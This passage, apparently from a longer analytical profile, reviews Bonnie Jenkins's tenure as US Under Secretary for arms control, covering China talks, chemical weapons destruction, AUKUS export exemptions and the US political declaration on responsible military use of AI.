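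The United States and China held one official meeting on arms control during Jenkins's term, in Washington in November 2023. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary who ran the arms control bureau under Jenkins, led the American side. The Americans suggested ways to reduce nuclear and space risks. Six months later, Jenkins said that China had declined a second meeting and given no substantive response.

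In July 2024 China formally suspended the talks and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Those sales went through Jenkins's office, which shows how awkward her combination of duties could be. Earlier that year she had told the House that the administration had notified Congress of more sales to Taiwan in a single year than at any time in three decades. But the decision to arm Taiwan was Biden's, and the sales may have been an excuse, since China had been avoiding the follow-up meeting for months.

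In February 2024, China proposed that the nuclear powers discuss a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Jenkins called the proposal positive but questioned what it would mean in practice and whether China was sincere. Van Hollen thought the administration was missing an opportunity and said he hoped she would at least talk to Beijing about it. Talking would have had little downside, though such a promise is very hard to verify.

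### The end of the chemical stockpile

On July 7, 2023, workers at an Army depot in Kentucky destroyed the last weapon in the declared US chemical stockpile, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. The United States once held nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical agents. It started destroying them in 1990, missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of 2012, and finished just before a later target of September 2023.

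This was the clearest success in arms control during Jenkins's term. The Defense Department and its contractors did the work over more than three decades, with funding from Congress. Jenkins's office represented the United States at the organization in The Hague that verified the destruction. She had earlier worked on the convention as an ACDA lawyer. In her House testimony, she said the country had "finally – finally" finished.

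She also said that an entire category of declared stockpiles was now gone, a statement that did not cover any undeclared stockpiles. In Senate testimony three months later, she accused Russia, which had reported destroying its own stockpile in 2017, of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops.

### AUKUS and the export rules

AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, began in September 2021 with two parts. Pillar One is to provide Australia with conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar Two is for jointly developing other military technology, including hypersonic missiles, undersea drones, quantum technology and artificial intelligence. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney counted 17 working groups created by the partners.

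American export law was an obstacle. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a US company generally needs a State Department license to send a listed military item to a foreigner. The rules cover technical information as well as hardware, and the recipient usually needs further permission to pass anything on. For example, an Australian engineer with drawings of an American sonar part might have to wait for US approval before showing them to a British colleague on the same project.

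The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2023) explains why the existing license exemptions were not enough for AUKUS. Treaties with Britain and Australia, in force since 2012 and 2013, had removed the license requirement for some trade among approved companies and agencies, but they excluded much of the technology AUKUS needed. Most US-Australian defense trade was also between governments, and license exemptions do not apply to that trade.

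The State Department had some reason to be careful. Canada had a broad exemption for years, but the department cut it back in 1999 after American defense items left Canada without authorization. It widened the exemption again in 2001, after Canada had tightened its controls. US law now requires a country to have export controls "at least comparable" to America's before getting a general exemption.

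In May 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken made Jenkins the senior official for carrying out the department's part of AUKUS. She already oversaw the bureau that issues export licenses. Its head, Assistant Secretary Jessica Lewis, told a House committee that month that "we're really looking for new exemptions," according to Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Working on New ITAR, AUKUS Exemptions, Official Says* (2023). The administration sent Congress a draft law in June, and in December Congress passed a similar one, which gave the department 120 days to decide whether Australia and Britain qualified for an exemption.

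Jenkins told the House in February 2024 that such a review usually takes six to twelve months, but her staff were working to meet the April deadline. Britain had passed the necessary legislation and Australia was still considering its own, according to Nextgov's *US reviews export controls in Britain, Australia for high-tech arms sales exemptions* (2024). She defended the review, saying that China would try to steal whatever the three countries shared.

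The department missed the deadline and took a 120-day extension. Jenkins said it could "probably" meet the new deadline, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Likely to Meet New Deadline for AUKUS ITAR Exemption, Official Says* (2024). Risch complained that AUKUS trade was "still little more than an idea" almost three years after the announcement. He was right about the three years, but the missed deadline accounted for only the last four months. Congress did not pass the law until December 2023, and Australia's parliament did not finish its part until the end of March 2024.

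The department certified both countries in mid-August 2024, and the exemption took effect on September 1. It let approved companies and agencies in the three countries exchange most military items and technical data without a license. Australia's government estimated that the exemption covered over 70 percent of ITAR-controlled American defense exports to Australia. The exemption excluded some of the most sensitive technology, including many missile items and anything specific to naval nuclear propulsion. Risch had already asked for a faster route for hypersonic weapons and drones, which he expected the exemption not to cover.

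The change did much less for the submarines. Separate laws govern them, and the main difficulty is that American shipyards build about 1.2 attack submarines a year, but the US Navy wants two for itself. Jenkins said in November 2023 that the partnership could not succeed without industry, as Fabey (2023) reported for the defense publisher Janes.

The submarines also seem at odds with her earlier work at the Nuclear Security Summits, where she had helped persuade countries to give up highly enriched uranium. AUKUS will deliver submarine reactors fueled with it to Australia, which has no nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation specialists worried that other countries would cite the precedent to keep nuclear material away from international inspectors. Jenkins promised "the highest nonproliferation standard," and the partners agreed that the reactors would arrive sealed and that Australia would not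 enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. These precautions are sensible, but they cannot stop another government from claiming the same right on weaker terms.

Jenkins had the most control over the outcome on AUKUS, and her office delivered a concrete change. Her partners wanted the same result she did, which was never true of Russia or China.

### Her strategy and its critics

Jenkins gave her own account of the period in *Meeting the 21st Century's Security Challenges Together* (2024), a speech delivered on March 8 at a university in Wellington, New Zealand. She said the solutions to new threats were "no longer just the traditional mechanisms." Her examples, which relied on voluntary cooperation, included the US declaration on military AI, a group of countries disrupting illegal oil deliveries to North Korea, and a code of conduct, joined by 26 states, on exporting technology that governments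 could use to violate human rights.

She had similar examples from space. In 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites. Such tests leave debris in orbit for years. By May 2024, 37 other countries had made the same promise, but Russia and China, which had both carried out such tests, did not join.

In Wellington, Jenkins also defended America's record on disarmament, pointing out that the country had cut its nuclear stockpile by 88 percent from its Cold War peak, to 3,750 weapons in 2020. That reduction happened before she took office. The government later disclosed that it had 3,748 weapons in September 2023.

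Biden's nuclear policy turned out roughly as critics on the left had feared. At Jenkins's confirmation hearing, Markey had objected to two Trump-era weapons, a low-yield submarine warhead and a new nuclear cruise missile. In his 2022 nuclear review, Biden kept the warhead and canceled the missile, but Congress funded the missile anyway. Biden also declined in the review to promise that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first. Jenkins did not make these decisions, but she publicly defended the review's combination of deterrence and arms control.

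Risch thought the administration was far too eager for arms control. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Ranking Member Risch Opening Statement at Hearing on Arms Control and Deterrence*, he called the extension of New START "a gift to Russia" and accused the administration of "begging" China to talk. He also wanted to consider putting American nuclear weapons back in Asia. He was right that neither Russia nor China was interested in arms control. But the extension kept a legal limit on Russia's long-range forces for five more years, and it didn't require the United States to give up anything it was then planning to build.

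### After she left

Jenkins left office at the end of December 2024. Meridian's *T.H. Bonnie Jenkins* dates her service from July 2021 to December 2024. Some summaries give 2025, probably because the Biden administration lasted until January 20. Eliot Kang, the assistant secretary for nonproliferation, filled in for the administration's last three weeks. Jenkins became a visiting professor on January 1, 2025, according to George Washington University's *Ambassador Bonnie Denise Jenkins Appointed Shapiro Visiting Professor of International Affairs* (2024).

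Her successor, Thomas DiNanno, took office in October 2025. Marco Rubio, Trump's secretary of state, was merging the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus and cutting about 22 percent of the under secretary's staff, according to Legis1, which follows Congress. Arms control had its own agency when Jenkins started. The under secretary's office also took on counterterrorism and the fight against drug trafficking.

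New START expired on February 5, 2026. Trump declined to extend it, calling it badly negotiated. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, note that this left the world without enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s, and argue that a deal with Russia alone would no longer be enough. DiNanno told the Senate in March that building new American weapons would get China to negotiate (Salem 2026, *Arms control head says continued weapons modernization will grab China's "attention"*). Jenkins had tried to do so through diplomatic pressure and had managed one meeting.

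Jenkins's public comments on arms control soon after leaving the post were general. In January 2025 she told GW Today (*Ambassador Bonnie Jenkins Joined the Elliott School as Shapiro Visiting Professor*, 2025) that her course would cover new security problems for which "there are no answers yet" and how to adjust strategies as conditions change. She also repeated her case for bringing more women and people of color into the field.

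## Jenkins and the US declaration on military AI

In 2019 the interviewer for Effective Altruism asked Jenkins how artificial intelligence might change nuclear weapons, particularly their automatic deployment. She said she thought about the subject but, unlike many of her colleagues, did not work on it. The rest of her answer was mostly about countries using new technology to pry into each other's secrets. When the interviewer pressed her on automatic deployment, she said it would make the world less safe and doubted that anyone would want it.

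Less than four years later, as Under Secretary of State, she was presenting American policy on military AI to other governments.

### The launch in The Hague

The Netherlands and South Korea organized the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague on February 15 and 16, 2023. About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. Until then, governments had discussed military AI mainly in a UN expert group in Geneva, which deals only with lethal autonomous weapons (those that can select and attack targets without further human action). The summit also covered the many other military uses of AI, such as planning and intelligence.

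Fifty-seven governments, including the United States and China, agreed on a "call to action", which was mostly a promise to keep talking and share good practice. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse it. The organizers had not invited Russia.

In her speech on the second day, Jenkins described the American approach as "responsible speed", according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. She meant that the armed forces should pursue the benefits of AI while paying attention to safety and the laws of war. She did not propose slowing down. The phrase is less helpful when speed and responsibility conflict, such as when proper testing would delay a system that troops want now.

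She then launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of twelve practices that the United States hoped other countries would adopt. Corder (2023), in *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative*, reported her saying that it could be "a focal point for international cooperation." At the time it was only an American document, and she said the United States would take comments from other governments.

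Jenkins was the declaration's most senior advocate at the State Department, but much of its content came from the Pentagon. The Defense Department had adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, NATO had adopted very similar ones in 2021, and the Pentagon had updated its directive on autonomous weapons three weeks before the summit. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the declaration. His commentary with an Army legal adviser, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), credits civilian and military staff in the State and Defense Departments, along with allies and partners. At the State Department, Mallory Stewart's arms control bureau was responsible for the work.

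### What an endorsing state promises

Other governments endorsed a revised version, which the United States released in November 2023. It covers "military AI capabilities", a much wider term than autonomous weapons. AI here means machines doing tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognizing patterns or making predictions. Steene and Jenks explain that the term includes weapons, software that advises commanders, systems that combine intelligence from many sensors, and programs for payroll and promotions.

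The revised version sets out ten measures for states. They should ensure their armed forces adopt the principles and take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI within international law. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure could do serious harm. Each system should have a defined purpose, and engineers should test it against that purpose throughout its life. Its users should know what it can and cannot do. States should also try to reduce unintended bias, keep records that their own defense staff can audit, and have safeguards against failure, such as a way to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways.

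The governments said that the declaration was not legally binding, and they wrote its measures as things that states "should" do. The laws of war still apply, so a commander who uses AI to choose targets must distinguish soldiers from civilians whether or not the country has endorsed the declaration. A country that endorses it and then skips the testing breaks a promise to other governments, but no court or inspector can enforce that promise.

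An army whose government has endorsed the declaration might want software that searches drone video for enemy artillery and marks each suspected gun on a screen, so that an officer can decide whether to fire. The army would first define the job narrowly, perhaps as finding large guns in open country in daylight. Because a mistake could kill people, a senior official would review the project before development and again before troops received the software. Lawyers would consider whether officers could use the software and still meet their duty to check that a target is military.

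The engineers would record where their training images came from. If most of those images showed one country's farmland, the software might mistake another country's tractors for guns, and the records would help an auditor find the cause. The engineers would also test the software on new video, including scenes with smoke, bad weather and civilian vehicles. If it kept learning from each day's footage, somebody would have to check that it had not become worse at leaving civilians alone.

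Officers would then need training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without thinking. This may be the hardest part, because an officer who has seen the software identify 200 guns correctly will not look very carefully at the next one, especially under fire. Finally, if the software began marking ambulances as targets, the unit should be able to turn it off and go back to human analysts.

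The army could do all this and still have to settle the hardest questions alone. The declaration sets no maximum error rate and no minimum time for an officer to study a target. Only the state's own defense personnel need to be able to audit the records, so outsiders have no right to check them. Endorsing states promise to publish "appropriate" information about what they have done, and some form of that word occurs in six of the ten measures. Steene and Jenks sensibly justify it for testing and safeguards on the grounds that precautions should match the harm a failure could cause. Payroll software doesn't need the same testing as a missile. But the flexible wording also makes it very hard to show that a government has broken its word.

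### From twelve practices to ten

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the twelve practices in the February 2023 declaration. The November text differs from them.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans stay in control of actions critical to a decision on nuclear use | No mention |
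| Human judgment | Staff exercise care, including "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Staff exercise "appropriate care" |
| Shutting systems down | Engineers build in the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system | Deactivation is one example of a safeguard |
| Development records | Auditable | Auditable and transparent to the state's own defense staff |
| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce the risk |
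| Protecting civilians | Covered only through existing law | States should also consider using AI to protect civilians better |
| Exports | States should discuss how the practices apply to AI they export | No mention |

The numbered list no longer included two practices, the nuclear clause and a promise to continue discussions. The promise moved to a separate set of commitments at the end of the text and no longer mentioned exports.

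In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, attributes most of the changes to haggling over individual words and considers all of them except the nuclear deletion either improvements or very minor. That seems too generous. The new language on automation bias is useful, but the phrase about human judgment was one of the few places where the original text directly addressed how much a person should decide. The November version still refers to a responsible human chain of command and to users making informed judgments, so the idea survived in a weaker form.

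The nuclear clause was the bigger loss. Jenkins had promoted it only weeks earlier, during the UN General Assembly in September 2023. "There has to be a human involved in any kind of nuclear employment," she said, according to VOA's *The Road to Responsible AI in the Military Arena*. She wanted countries without nuclear weapons to adopt the principle too, because wider support would make it a stronger norm.

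By November, the declaration no longer included the provision on nuclear weapons. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) cites the official explanation Jenkins gave at a launch event on November 13. She said American consultations with allies had suggested that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion".

According to Depp, many of the allies objected because they did not want to seem to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing on how to control them. This is his explanation rather than the government's, but it is plausible because Austria, Ireland and Malta, which all endorsed the November text, belong to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. If Depp is right, the clause failed to win over the countries whose support Jenkins had hoped would strengthen it.

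American policy stayed the same after the deletion. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise in a joint paper in 2022, and the wording reappeared at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 countries endorsed that summit's "blueprint for action", including four with nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. Two months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

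So the principle did better outside the declaration than it probably would have inside it. It is still loose, because the nuclear powers have no agreed rules on which AI tools they may use around a nuclear decision. If a president ordered a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human would still be in control, at least formally.

### Who endorsed it

The United States announced no other endorsers for more than eight months. On November 1, 2023, during a visit to London, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 31 countries had joined, making 32 with the United States (White House, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives*, 2023). Later that month, the Defense Department reported that the total had reached 47 (Vergun, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023).

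After that, the number of endorsing countries rose slowly. In Wellington on March 8, 2024, Jenkins put it at 52, and two more countries had joined by the end of the first meeting of endorsing states later that month. In October, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks put it at almost 60, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use*. By late November, a month before Jenkins left office, Su and colleagues count 58, only 11 more than a year earlier.

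The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (November 2023) does not list China, Russia, India, Pakistan or Israel among its countries. Depp still counted India, Pakistan and Israel as holdouts in March 2024. According to Nordot, a State Department official confirmed that spring that China and Russia had not joined.

The list included some important military powers, such as Britain, France, South Korea and Türkiye. But 29 of its 46 countries, counting the United States, were NATO members, and nearly all of those had accepted similar principles through the alliance two years before, so the declaration changed little for them. Depp says the same of the declaration as a whole, arguing that an agreement among countries that already agree records a norm without changing what anyone does. Endorsements from countries outside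 NATO, such as Malawi, Morocco and Singapore, therefore mattered more to the United States than those countries' military strength would suggest.

The endorsing states first met on March 19 and 20, 2024, at the University of Maryland. CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024) records 161 representatives from 60 countries, some of them online. Stewart gave the main speech on the first day, and Madeline Mortelmans, a Pentagon official, gave the main speech on the second. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands explained how they were implementing the measures, and the Pentagon demonstrated a public toolkit for checking AI projects. Delegates repeatedly discussed biased data, which in a targeting system could lead soldiers to mistake civilians for fighters.

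They also planned three working groups, on accountability, oversight and assurance (the testing needed to be confident that a system works). Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States were to chair them, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The declaration's general wording needed this practical work. Jenkins had said in Wellington, a year after the launch, that the declaration was a foundation for discussing what "responsible" use means.

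### The case for a treaty

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, attacked the declaration from the start. One of its officials called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and accused the United States of trying to undermine the effort to negotiate a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder.

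Many governments agreed with the campaigners. Most countries in the Geneva expert group wanted binding rules, but the group works by consensus, so a few countries could block them. A week after Jenkins's speech, 33 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for urgent negotiations on a treaty. That July, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a treaty by 2026 that would ban lethal autonomous weapons operating without human control and regulate the rest.

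In written answers to the defense publication Breaking Defense, the U.S. State Department (2023) argued against treaty negotiations, which it said would probably fail because governments in Geneva still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve. It said the laws of war already applied to these weapons, and that working out what those laws required would be more useful. The department presented the declaration as separate from the Geneva talks and as a foundation for agreement on the wider military use of AI.

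The group had indeed met since 2016 without agreeing on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. But the United States was one of the countries opposing a binding agreement, so it was partly citing a deadlock it helped maintain. Negotiators also often settle definitions during treaty talks rather than before them.

Austria's actions are some evidence against the charge that the declaration undermined efforts to reach a treaty. Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed treaty negotiations in 2018, yet Austria endorsed the declaration and agreed to help chair its working groups, so it apparently saw no need to choose between the two. The declaration also covers the artillery-spotting software described above, which a ban on fully autonomous weapons probably would not, because an officer decides whether to fire.

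The campaigners' stronger point is that a government that wants to field a badly tested weapon can endorse the declaration, publish a few pages about its principles and field the weapon anyway. A treaty might not stop it either, but other countries could at least accuse it of breaking the law.

### After the change of administration

A later article in Just Security reports that the declaration's meetings and working groups stopped when the administration changed in 2025. Because the declaration was a political commitment, the United States could end this work at any time by no longer organizing it. The other endorsing states could still apply the ten measures at home.

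American policy on REAIM changed too. Under Biden, the United States endorsed the Seoul blueprint, which China declined to support, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. Neither country signed the joint declaration at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending did, according to ThePrint. Some delegates blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which made governments wary of joint statements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

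Like the earlier texts, the Spanish text was not binding. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, rigorous testing, and training for operators. The copy from Spain's Foreign Ministry also lists legal reviews and audit records. The United States had spent almost two years asking other countries to accept most of these ideas through its own declaration.

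The content is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for its refusal. In *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, a student project for the UN's disarmament research institute, Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) link the refusal to a general turn away from multilateral agreements. They point to the AI plan of July 2025, in which the administration complained that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome" regulation. The Pentagon was meanwhile pursuing an "AI-first" policy that included using AI in planning campaigns and carrying out attacks.

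China, which never joined Jenkins's declaration, said in a November 2025 white paper that humans should bear the ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons systems should be under human control, according to the Arms Control Association. This position is broader than the one Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has also called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them.

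Russia has a point about the definitions. "Human control" could mean choosing each target or merely switching the system on, and a government that makes the promise unilaterally can decide which it meant.
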